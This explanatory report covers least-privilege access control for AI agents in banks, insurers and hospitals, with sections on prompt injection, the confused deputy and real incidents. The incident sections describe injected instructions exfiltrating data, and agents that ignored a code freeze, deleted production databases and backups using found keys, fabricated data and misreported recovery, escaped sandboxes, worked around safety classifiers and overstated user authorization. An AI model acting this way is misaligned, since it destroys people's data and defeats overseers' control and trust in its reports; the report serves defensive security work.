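# Least privilege for AI tools connected to enterprise systems in regulated industries

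## What is least privilege, and why is it harder to apply to an AI tool?

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a person or program should have only the access required for its current task, and only for as long as the task requires it. Under this rule, a hospital pharmacist can open prescriptions but not payroll records, and a program that prints invoices can read the invoice table but not change it.

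Banks, insurers, hospitals, drug makers and utilities now connect AI tools to the systems that hold their customer records, move their money and run their operations. Some of these tools only read and draft, such as an assistant that summarizes a patient's chart. Others are AI agents, which choose and carry out steps in other systems. An agent might look up a claim, write to the customer and issue the payment. Least privilege applies to all these tools, but it is harder to follow with an agent, mainly because nobody can list in advance everything the agent will need, and because text written by a stranger can change what it does.

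### The rule and the machinery around it

The standard statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists it as one of eight design principles for secure systems. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*). Their main reason was that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, so unintended uses of a privilege become less likely. Security teams now use the term "blast radius" for the most harm a tool could cause with its access if it failed or an attacker hijacked it.

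Least privilege limits how long a permission lasts as well as what it covers. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) restates the rule so that any extra right needed for one action expires as soon as the action is complete. Permission that stays in force between tasks is called standing access, and most companies have a great deal of it.

Software enforces least privilege through several older ideas, including authentication and authorization. Authentication establishes who is making a request, as when a nurse taps a badge and enters a PIN. Authorization determines what that person may do. The nurse may be able to open charts on one ward, for example, but not the hospital's accounts. A valid login doesn't show that a particular request is a good idea, and this matters a good deal for AI tools.

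The simplest form of authorization is a list of named people attached to each file. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) explain in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* that such lists become outdated because owners forget to remove people and users accumulate privileges. Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs instead, so a manager can open one set of records and an analyst another. Attribute-based access control checks facts about the person, the record and the circumstances at the time of each request. One such rule lets nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients, and a hospital could add conditions about location or recent privacy training. These conditions are hard to handle with roles because each combination needs a new role.

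Separation of duties keeps any one person from both starting and approving a sensitive action. The *SoD* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example that whoever authorizes a paycheck should not also prepare it.

NIST's *least privilege* entry covers "processes acting on behalf of users", so the definition already includes AI tools. Hu and colleagues likewise allow requests from a "non-person entity", as long as a person or organization with the authority to act backs each operation.

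### How an AI tool reaches a company's systems

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a database itself. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, says the model "never runs anything on its own".

Suppose an employee of an insurer asks an agent whether a claim is ready to pay. The insurer's developers have given the model a list of tools that describes each one and the inputs it takes. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request to a connected system, in this case to look up the claim by its number. Other software reads the request and runs the query, logging in to the claims database with a credential (a password, key or token) that the insurer issued. The database checks the credential and returns the record. The software adds the record to the conversation and the model reads it. The model may then request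 the repair estimate, and the process repeats until it gives a final answer.

What the tool can reach depends on its credential and on the software around the model. A security team can control both without understanding the model. The team can also add an enforcement point, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses each call according to written rules.

Some tools, including web search and code execution, are an exception because Anthropic's servers run them. The customer's software usually receives a record of the calls only afterwards, so the customer's main decision is whether to switch the tool on.

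Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format for linking AI systems to other services. The US National Security Agency published security guidance for MCP in May 2026 as adoption accelerated (NSA, 2026). The current specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), lets a server list only the tools that the caller's permissions allow. The tools are "model-controlled", meaning the model picks which to call and when.

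### Where the old method strains

Security engineers used to work out a program's minimum access by examining its code. A phone app does a fixed set of things, its developer chooses permissions to match, and anyone with the code can check whether the app needs them. An agent has no such code to inspect, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. It receives a request in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes.

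One example is a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where software teams track their work, to report that the team is done. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box, but nobody could have specified those permissions before the task arrived. If the user then asks the same agent to summarize the issue, it should lose permission to write. By this time, though, the agent's working text includes material from the page, which a stranger may have written, so software that derives new permissions from that text could be deriving them from an attacker's words. Clearing the text first is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned.

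A company that grants access in advance avoids this problem, but it has to give the agent access to everything that any task might need. One insurance claim needs a police report, another needs medical records, and a third needs the customer's payment history, so the agent ends up with far more access than it needs for any one claim. Zhang and colleagues point out more generally that fixed, hand-written access policies soon become inadequate when plans change with each new fact.

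The model also receives the employee's request, the company's standing instructions and the contents of every document as one run of text. This makes prompt injection possible, where the model follows instructions in a document, email or web page that it should treat only as data. An invoice, for example, might contain an instruction to change the supplier's bank details, written in white type on a white background.

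A flat ban on following instructions found in documents would make agents less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent has to follow a tool's documentation in order to use the tool. An agent summarizing one GitLab issue may also sensibly decide to read a second issue that the first depends on. These cases differ from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but agents have poor information about the source. Browser makers dealt with a similar problem, scripts from other sites, by using sandboxes and rules about which scripts may load. Agents have no equally dependable protection.

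Developers can train a model to ignore hostile instructions, which helps but does not enforce a limit the way a permission does. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a safeguard that blocks 99% of unauthorized requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to find. If a database login has no right to delete records, the database rejects every deletion attempted through it, even when hostile instructions have persuaded the model to try.

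Least privilege is also harder to apply to an AI tool because the tool works so quickly. Access rules written for employees have always relied a little on employees being slow. A clerk with too much access who misreads an instruction will make a handful of bad changes before a colleague asks about them, but in that time an agent could work through the whole customer file. Reviewing each call would be too slow to prevent this. As an illustration, an agent that makes a call every two seconds makes 1,800 an hour, while a reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each call can check 120.

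The last difficulty has more to do with the people building the tool. Companies buy agents to handle cases that nobody scripted, and Christodorescu and colleagues describe a direct trade-off between giving an agent more access to improve its performance and limiting it to the minimum. When an agent lacks a permission it needs, a task fails and someone complains, but nobody notices an unnecessary permission until something goes wrong. Builders therefore grant broad access, even for predictable work that needs much less.

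The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarized government guidance that companies should bring agents into their existing security frameworks, using least privilege alongside other established principles. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) says that traditional protections remain necessary, but that agentic systems bring risks these protections do not adequately address. Christodorescu and colleagues go further and suspect that provable defenses based on a probabilistic model may be impossible. None of these sources proposes abandoning least privilege, but it is unclear whether a company can work out the minimum access a given task requires, and whether that minimum is small enough to be reassuring. It probably is for a tool that copies totals from invoices into a ledger, but it may be uncomfortably large for an agent told to resolve a customer's complaint.

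### The confused deputy

One kind of failure can occur even when every access check works correctly. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes such an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the engineers gave it permission to write to that directory. The directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered that directory, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

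Hardy could not find a faulty part. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when someone later gave the compiler a new permission. Making the compiler refuse certain file names would not have solved the problem, because some users had legitimate reasons to write to that directory and the list of sensitive files would keep growing. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to mark which authority it was using. This is why a program is called a confused deputy when it has legitimate authority and someone induces it to use that authority on behalf of a person who lacks it.

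An AI assistant that reads outside email fits this description closely. The assistant holds an employee's authority over the mailbox, and an outsider supplies text, much as the Tymshare user supplied a file name. If the text includes an instruction to find last month's contracts and forward them, and the model follows it, the mail server checks the assistant's credential and finds it valid. Christodorescu and colleagues record an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a hidden prompt in a message led the assistant to collect private data. The email case is worse than Hardy's in one respect, because the outsider needs only an email address, while the Tymshare user had an account.

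Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may have access to a particular object. The compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file and use another, supplied by the user, for the debugging output, instead of having a general right to write in the directory. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security vendor's post, recommends the same remedy for AI agents, where it partly works. An assistant with a ticket only to read one message cannot forward the contracts, whatever the message contains. But an assistant that must answer the message from the company's files needs tickets for the files and for sending mail, and the model still mixes the employee's wishes with the outsider's in a single run of text.

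### Access and autonomy

A company sets a tool's access, meaning what it can reach, separately from its autonomy, meaning what it may do without asking. People often confuse the two, perhaps because a trusted employee tends to get more of both at once. An assistant with wide access but little autonomy might read an entire mailbox and send nothing until a person approves the draft. A refund agent might have narrow access and more autonomy, seeing only the orders table but issuing refunds of up to $50 without approval.

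The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification also separates access from autonomy. A caller's permissions can determine which tools appear in its list, which is a matter of access. Prompts that ask a user to confirm an operation, and a person's ability to deny a call, concern autonomy. Servers "must" implement access controls, but client applications only "should" ask for confirmation on sensitive operations, so a product can comply with the specification without ever asking a user for confirmation.

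Limiting only an AI tool's access or only its autonomy leaves a gap. Human approval usually covers visible actions, such as sending a payment or an email, and comes after the tool has already read the data. An assistant with access to all personnel files can put a colleague's salary into a routine letter, and the manager who approves the letter may not notice. If access is narrow but autonomy is not limited, a tool that can only issue refunds can still issue thousands of wrong ones.

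Suppose an agent issues 10,000 refunds a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong, or 50 errors. If its credential caps each refund at $100, those errors cost at most $5,000 a month. If the cap is $10,000, they could cost up to $500,000. The cap is a permission that limits the harm from each error. The company also needs good evidence of the error rate before it lets the agent issue refunds without review.

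An error rate measured on ordinary customers no longer applies once an attacker finds wording that works and sends it repeatedly. Even with the $100 cap on each refund, 10,000 refunds a month would expose $1 million, so the agent's credential also needs a limit on the daily total.

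## What has happened when AI tools held more access than they needed?

Published incidents from 2025 and 2026 involve three causes of harm. In some, an outside attacker took control of the tool or its credentials. In others, the tool made a mistake, such as confusing two databases. In still others, the model did something that nobody had asked for or that someone had forbidden.

Most well-documented cases come from software companies. The case below from a regulated sector, US banking, involves agents that belonged to the banks' customers.

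### Attacks through the tool or its credentials

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers an employee's questions from the employee's email, files and other Microsoft services. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call it "zero-click" because an outsider could extract company data by sending one email, without the employee clicking anything. The email carried a prompt injection, so when Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question, the model could attach internal data to a web address on the attacker's server. The attack got past both Microsoft's classifier for catching injected instructions and its filter for removing outside links.

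The Aim Labs researchers who found the flaw contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it outside research, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

Copilot could read across all the services the employee had connected, though most questions need only a handful of documents. Narrower read access would have reduced how much an attacker could take, but restricting where Copilot could send data would have helped more. Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, points to a combination found in a dozen earlier products: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a route by which data can leave. The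 route out is the easiest of these to remove, because employees want the assistant to read both their mail and their files. A tool that summarizes mail does not need to contact a server chosen by the sender. If an enforcement point had blocked requests to unapproved addresses, the data would have stayed inside the organization even after the model followed the attacker's instructions.

The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens in August 2025 did far more actual damage, and it did not involve the model. Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Salesloft's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. The connection gave Drift standing access through OAuth tokens, which let one program access another without a password, and refresh tokens, which obtain new tokens when the old ones expire.

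Attackers stole the tokens and used them between August 8 and at least August 18 to export large volumes of data, according to an advisory from Google Threat Intelligence Group. The group's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists support cases, customer accounts, user lists and sales opportunities among the stolen records. The attackers searched the records for login keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake, presumably because people had pasted keys there. The UAE Cyber Security Council warned that the campaign had spread beyond Salesforce to other systems connected to Drift.

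A sales chat agent needs to create a contact and perhaps look up one account at a time. It seems to have no need to export a company's support cases in bulk. A token restricted to a few kinds of record would have kept the attackers away from much of this data, and a cap on records per hour would have slowed the export enough for someone to notice. Customers could also have kept login keys out of their Salesforce records. An attacker who takes over a tool can reach any other system that the data it reads will unlock, and the tool's list of permissions won't show which systems those are.

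### An honest error

In an honest error, the model attempts the task it was set and gets it wrong. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes an example from July 2026. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production (live) environment for the test environment and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data, and Antipov concludes that unlimited rights are expensive.

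The agent had access to the live database but needed access only to the test copy. With a login valid only for the test copy, the same mistake would have produced an error message. Least privilege works best in cases like this, because the limit has almost no downside and doesn't depend on the model correctly identifying which database it is in. Human developers make this mistake too, so many companies already keep separate credentials for the live and test databases.

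### Models that went beyond their instructions

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software, deleted a live production database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application. He had explicitly told it not to change any code, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public list of AI incidents. The agent also fabricated data afterwards. When Lemkin asked about restoring the database, it first said a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data by hand, Fortune (2025) reported.

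An agent doing development work needs no access to production, and during a freeze on changes it needs no write access anywhere. Lemkin had imposed the freeze only by instructing the agent in the conversation, and the agent's credential still allowed deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating development and production databases automatically and built a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change live code, so that permissions, rather than instructions, enforce these limits.

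It is unclear why the agent ignored the freeze. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's later explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking". Models generate such explanations when asked, the same way they generate any other text, so this one is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. The company was a startup called PocketOS, and the agent was running on a Claude Opus model in the coding tool Cursor. According to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to reach the production database, then deleted the database and its backups. Smith's account is a blog post written months after the incident, and the exact type of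 key is uncertain.

If Smith is right, nobody at PocketOS had decided to give the agent production access. The agent had its own permissions plus those of every credential it could read. A security team that reviews only the permissions it assigned will miss the access that comes from those credentials. Ordinary limits would have helped: keeping keys out of code, giving each key the fewest rights possible, and storing backups where the key that deletes the database cannot delete them.

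The banking case became public in October 2026. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that large US banks had detected outside AI agents at work in customers' accounts. In many cases customers had given an agent their username and password, which breaks the banks' terms of service. An agent with these credentials can do whatever the customer can do online, including making payments, even if its task is only to add up last month's spending. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cited sources at several banks who said that agents had acted independently of their users' instructions. The banks may also have commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out, so their description deserves some caution.

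A separate login that lets an agent read balances but not move money would have reduced the risk, but only the bank can create one. The banks initially responded by restricting the agents (Abdullahi, 2026, *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*).

### How often do models overstep?

AI developers have started to measure this third cause in tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model available to approved organizations in fields such as cybersecurity. Anthropic tested the model in a sandbox (a closed environment meant to isolate software from other systems) that it had deliberately weakened. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier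 Mythos 5.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% suggests that developers can substantially reduce this behavior. It also means that two models with nearly the same name can differ more than twelvefold, so a company that tested its agent on one version knows rather little about the next. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports the same improvement, but both articles rely on Anthropic's own testing, so they count as one piece of evidence.

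Anthropic built the scenarios to give the model an opening, so the 3.1% does not measure how often this would happen in ordinary work. Most office tasks may offer no opening, though a badly kept codebase like the one Smith describes may offer several. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

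Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, the model started other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model), and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task.

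That rate is only partly reassuring, because an agent may need dozens of completions for one task. With 50 completions per task and a rate of exactly 0.01%, about one task in 200 would include such an event if the events were spread evenly. The true figure could be lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit, or higher, because monitoring can miss events.

Rates can be much higher when a test invites aggressive behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute ran the exercise with internet access switched on, which is no longer its standard practice.

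### What narrower access would not have prevented

Separate credentials for test and production would almost certainly have prevented the July 2026 deletion and the one at Replit. The other cases are weaker evidence for least privilege.

Salesloft's customers could not have prevented the theft of the Drift tokens from Salesloft, but they could have limited what the tokens gave access to. This would have made the breach smaller, perhaps much smaller.

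EchoLeak raises a harder problem, which is that the minimum access a tool needs is sometimes dangerous. An assistant that answers outside email using the company's files needs every part of the combination that Willison warns about, so applying least privilege would not remove any of them. The company could restrict each reply to the sender's address, but this would not help if the sender is the attacker.

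Least privilege also cannot prevent errors inside the task. If the developer in Antipov's account had asked the agent to reorganize the live database, the agent would have needed permission to change it, and a wrong command could have destroyed the same data. A backup that the agent cannot touch, or a person who reads the command before it runs, would help in that case.

In a related argument about banks, Galletti (2026) writes in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent can take an unexpected action to reach its goal, and that staff may struggle to spot the resulting weakness at the time. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of payment alerts might close them without investigating. Every access check would pass, because the agent needs permission to close alerts.

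Limiting a tool's permissions does not make its reports accurate. Separate databases would have saved Lemkin's data, but the agent could still have fabricated records in the development copy and given a wrong answer about the rollback. A manager who relies on an agent's account of its work needs an independent way to check it.

Finally, a permission limits an AI tool only if the software enforcing it works. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. US banks have since tightened controls on AI agents, Hindustan Times reported in *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* (2026). Ordinary office agents operate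 in very different conditions from these tests, but a company should not assume that an isolated environment will always contain an agent.

### Why published incidents cannot give a rate

Counting cases like these does not show that AI tools fail often, or that excessive access makes them fail more.

Lists of incidents can't be used to calculate how often AI tools cause damage, because they don't include the number of tools in use or tasks carried out. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Assuming one case per agent, nearly 2% of agents caused damage if the cases came from 10,000 agents, but only about 0.002% did if they came from 10 million. A security team would respond very differently to those two rates.

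The count is also unreliable. Drift could be one incident or more than 700, depending on whether one counts attacks or victims. EchoLeak appears in accounts of AI security failures although Microsoft knew of no victim. Many real failures never become public because nobody notices them or the company would rather not discuss them. Those that do tend to be dramatic. Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, but an AI agent that misreads one insurance claim in 300 probably won't make the news, even if it costs more in the end.

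Such lists also get details wrong. The OECD's entry on Replit, which has an AI-generated summary, describes permanent data loss, but Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data. Mallett describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, but it is another company's product that can run on Anthropic's models. Anyone who compiles statistics from these lists will repeat their mistakes.

In these cases, the tool's access largely determined how much was lost when something went wrong. The cases cannot show whether excessive access causes more failures, because they were selected for involving tools with too much access. Answering that question would require a comparison with similar tools that had narrow access, including all those that worked without trouble.

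The percentages in security vendors' surveys need careful reading. A typical question is whether a company has had an AI security incident in the past year, and the answer depends on what counts as an incident, which can range from a stolen database to an employee pasting a memo into a chatbot. A firm with a thousand agents and one mishap counts the same as a firm whose only agent fails every day. Respondents may also be people already worried enough to be looking for a security product. Vendors benefit from reporting a high number, and Cyera, for example, sells software for controlling AI agents. That doesn't make its 188 cases false, and they may be a useful catalog of what can go wrong, but a bank that wants to know how often its own agent will fail has to measure that agent's failures.

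## Under whose identity should an AI tool act?

When an AI tool opens a record or sends a payment, the receiving system has to attach the request to an account. That account determines what the tool can reach, and investigators will later find the account's name in the log. The tool can log in as the employee using it, log in through a service account that many people or tools share, or have its own identity and use access that a particular employee has delegated to it.

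Delegated access is probably the best default for an agent that works on behalf of employees. It also takes the most work to set up, and some tools don't need it.

### Logging in as the user

An assistant that logs in as a nurse can open the charts that the nurse can open, and no others. The hospital has already decided who may see what, so it doesn't need to write new rules. When the nurse moves to another ward, the assistant's access changes the same day. This arrangement suits a tool that only reads, especially if the nurse is watching it work.

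The nurse's access covers a whole job, but the assistant's task is usually a small part of it. An assistant summarizing one chart could also open the chart of every other patient on the ward, as well as the nurse's email. The hospital gave the nurse that access partly because of the nurse's training and license, which the assistant doesn't have.

The log is less useful when an AI assistant acts under a nurse's account. If the assistant changes a dose, the log lists the nurse as the person who changed it, and the nurse can't easily prove otherwise. If the assistant uses the nurse's password, the hospital can't cut off the assistant's access without making the nurse change the password.

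### Sharing a service account

A service account is a login for a program rather than a person. It suits work that runs without a user, such as matching invoices to purchase orders overnight, because there is no employee whose access the program could use. The program needs the same access every night, so a security team can write a short list of permissions and check it once. The job also keeps running after the person who set it up leaves the company. If each program has its own account, service accounts can come close to least privilege.

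Problems arise when an AI tool uses one account to serve many people. Suppose an insurer connects an assistant to its records through a single service account. The motor team needs accident reports, the life insurance team needs medical files and the personnel department needs salaries, so the account needs access to all three. If a motor clerk asks for a colleague's salary, the assistant becomes a confused deputy, using its own access for someone who lacks it, unless other software checks the clerk's rights. The salary database cannot make that check because it receives only the service account's identity.

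Sharing one account among several tools also causes problems. Microsoft, which sells identity management software, warns that shared secrets make it impossible to hold any one agent accountable and make revocation slow and incomplete. An insurer that suspects a problem with one tool has to replace a key that all its other tools depend on.

### An identity of its own, with delegated access

Here the agent has its own account, a stated purpose and a named employee who answers for it. Microsoft recommends keeping the identity stable and making the permissions temporary, so the agent holds very little access between tasks. Suppose a claims adjuster asks an agent to look at claim 4471:

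1. The adjuster signs in to the insurer's identity system, which gives the agent's software proof of the sign-in.
2. The software proves the agent's own identity, typically with a cryptographic key that the insurer issued to that agent alone.
3. The software sends both proofs to an authorization server and asks to read claim 4471. The server checks its rules and issues a token, a signed credential that expires in, say, five minutes. The token contains the adjuster's identity, the agent's identity, the permitted action and the one system that should accept it.
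4. The claims system checks the signature, the expiry time and the rest of the token, then returns the claim. Its log records that the agent read the claim on the adjuster's behalf.

The payroll system would reject this token, and the claims system would reject it after five minutes. The software around the model should hold the token, so that a prompt injection cannot trick the model into revealing it. The short life limits how long a thief could use a stolen token, but software can do a lot in five minutes, so the token's permissions also need to be narrow.

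Most of this runs on OAuth, the authorization standard under which the stolen Drift tokens were issued. OAuth defines how a server issues and delivers tokens, but companies decide how much access each token gives and for how long. OpenID Connect, a protocol built on OAuth, handles sign-in.

Engineers call the swap in step 3 token exchange, after a 2020 OAuth extension that lets software trade one token for another. The extension allows both delegation, where the new token identifies the user and the agent, and impersonation, where it identifies only the user. A product can therefore support token exchange and still produce logs that don't identify the agent, so a buyer should ask which of the two it uses.

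The Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorizes agents mainly through OAuth and follows the draft of OAuth 2.1 (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The 2025 versions of the MCP specification required a server to reject any token meant for a different service and barred it from passing a client's token to another service. But they made authorization optional, so a vendor's statement that a product "uses MCP" doesn't show that anything checks who is calling.

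Delegated access works only if every system checks the token. Microsoft warns that any connection relying on an earlier check becomes the weakest link. This is a problem for hospitals and banks, whose older systems may accept only a username and password. A company can put a gateway in front of such a system to check the token and then log in with a service account. The older system's log will still show only the service account, so the gateway has to keep a fuller record.

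### The intersection rule

A delegated agent should be able to do something only if the user may do it, the agent may do it and the task needs it. Its effective access is the intersection of those three sets. Suppose the adjuster asks the agent to settle claim 4471:

| Action | May the adjuster do it? | May the agent do it? | Does the task need it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read claim 4471 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
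| Read the fraud team's notes on the claim | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Pay the claim | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read an unrelated claim | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

Suppose a claims adjuster who can pay claims but can't read fraud notes uses an AI agent to work on a claim. The agent can read the notes, because fraud investigators use it too, but it isn't allowed to make payments. If the agent ran under a shared service account, the adjuster could read the notes through it. If it logged in as the adjuster, it could pay the claim. Under the intersection rule, the agent can do only what both it and the adjuster are allowed to do, so it does what it can without the notes and the adjuster makes the payment.

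Refusing the agent access to the unrelated claim is the hardest part in practice, because the insurer has lists of what the adjuster and the agent may do but no list of what each task needs. Small roles are the usual approximation. Microsoft gives examples such as "Create a draft ticket", and suggests activating any extra privilege only while a workflow needs it. A role for settling one motor claim, tied to one claim number, would exclude most of what the agent shouldn't touch.

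Limiting an agent to its user's permissions is sometimes too strict. An employee who wants to arrange a meeting may not be allowed to read colleagues' calendars, but an agent that could read them might return only a time when everyone is free. To allow this, a company has to give the agent some access that the employee lacks and control what the agent passes back.

The rule can also be too loose, because an employee might be entitled to read several records separately but not to see what they reveal together. Booth and colleagues' open questions include how to judge the sensitivity of data once an agent has combined it, and whether the user may see the result.

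### When agents work with other agents

Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents, and authority should shrink at each handover. If the claims agent asks a document-reading agent to summarize a police report, the second agent needs access to only that file, for about a minute. The claims agent's software should request a new, narrower token that identifies the adjuster and both agents. If it passes on its own token instead, the document agent can read the whole claim, and the log won't show that a second agent was involved.

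This doesn't work for specialist agents, which are useful because they can do things that other agents can't. An insurer might have a payment agent that pays claims at the request of the claims agent. The payment agent's software then has to check for itself that the adjuster approved the payment. If it treats the claims agent's request as sufficient, the claims agent can in effect make payments that its own permissions don't allow.

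A review that looks at one agent at a time will miss this, because each agent's permissions look reasonable. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such combinations before a company switches the agents on. The method starts with a map of the agents, in which an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads. Two agents that can message each other get arrows in both directions, because even an agent that only follows another's instructions sends back results, which can carry a prompt injection. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

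Parisel keeps only the arrows that join distant parts of the company. The company arranges its resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, large divisions at depth 1 and so on. For two different resources whose lowest shared branch is at depth *D*, the distance is

*d = F × 2^−(2D+1)*

where *F* runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is at depth 1. With *F* at 1.75, the distance between a Finance resource and an Engineering one is 1.75/8, or about 0.22. Between two teams inside Finance it is 1.75/32, or about 0.05. The security team chooses a threshold and drops an arrow if the greatest distance between the relevant permissions of the two agents falls below it. Parisel calls this distance a "compositional blast radius", but it measures how far apart two resources are in the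 organization rather than how much damage an agent could do.

A set of agents satisfies least autonomy if it meets these conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance.
- The company has explicitly approved every arrow.
- No path of arrows, in either direction, connects an agent that can approve an action to the agent that would benefit from the approval. Nor does any path connect areas that the company wants to keep separate.

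In one of Parisel's cases, one agent requests a release and writes the supporting evidence to a review queue, and another reads that evidence and decides. Neither agent can both request and approve, so separation of duties looks intact, and each has a distance of 0.22, well inside the limit of 0.5. But because the deciding agent relies on the requesting agent's evidence, an attacker who hijacked the requesting agent could obtain an approval without holding the right to approve.

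This warning is useful, but Parisel illustrates the theory with an invented example and doesn't test it on a real company. The model ignores timing and assigns zero distance between reading a record and deleting it. A bigger weakness is the threshold, which Parisel sets at exactly the distance between Finance and Engineering. If the requesting and deciding agents both handled supplier payments inside Finance, the distance between them could be no more than about 0.06. The arrow would disappear, and the method would miss an ordinary kind of payment fraud. A lower threshold would catch it but leave many more arrows to review. A company with a dozen agents could probably draw all the arrows by hand without the arithmetic.

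Auditors face the same problem when they test controls one step at a time. Daly's *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (2026) quotes Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, as saying that auditors must also test an AI agent's whole sequence of actions and its authority throughout.

### What NIST has proposed

In February 2026, NIST published a draft paper that Booth and colleagues wrote for it. The paper proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence to show how existing identity standards can work for AI agents. The center would build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide.

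The project would look at how to tell agents apart from people, tie each agent to a user, and log what agents do. One candidate technology is SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs and could handle step 2 above. The project would also track where an agent's inputs came from. This may be the most ambitious part, because an access decision could then depend on whether a stranger wrote the text the agent has just read.

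Much of the paper consists of questions. One is how to establish least privilege for an agent when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Others are how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to connect the agent's identity to that of the person who approved the action.

NIST took comments until April 2 and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session scheduled for November 10. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, described the center's project as still planned. Companies are therefore setting up agent identities now without the guide NIST intends to produce.

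The project would also begin with agents inside a company, where the company can control both the agents and the systems they use. It might later cover agents from untrusted outside sources, the kind that US banks had to deal with in October 2026.

### The banks and the outside agents

These agents logged in as the user, with passwords that customers had given them. The banks had neither chosen the agents nor tested them.

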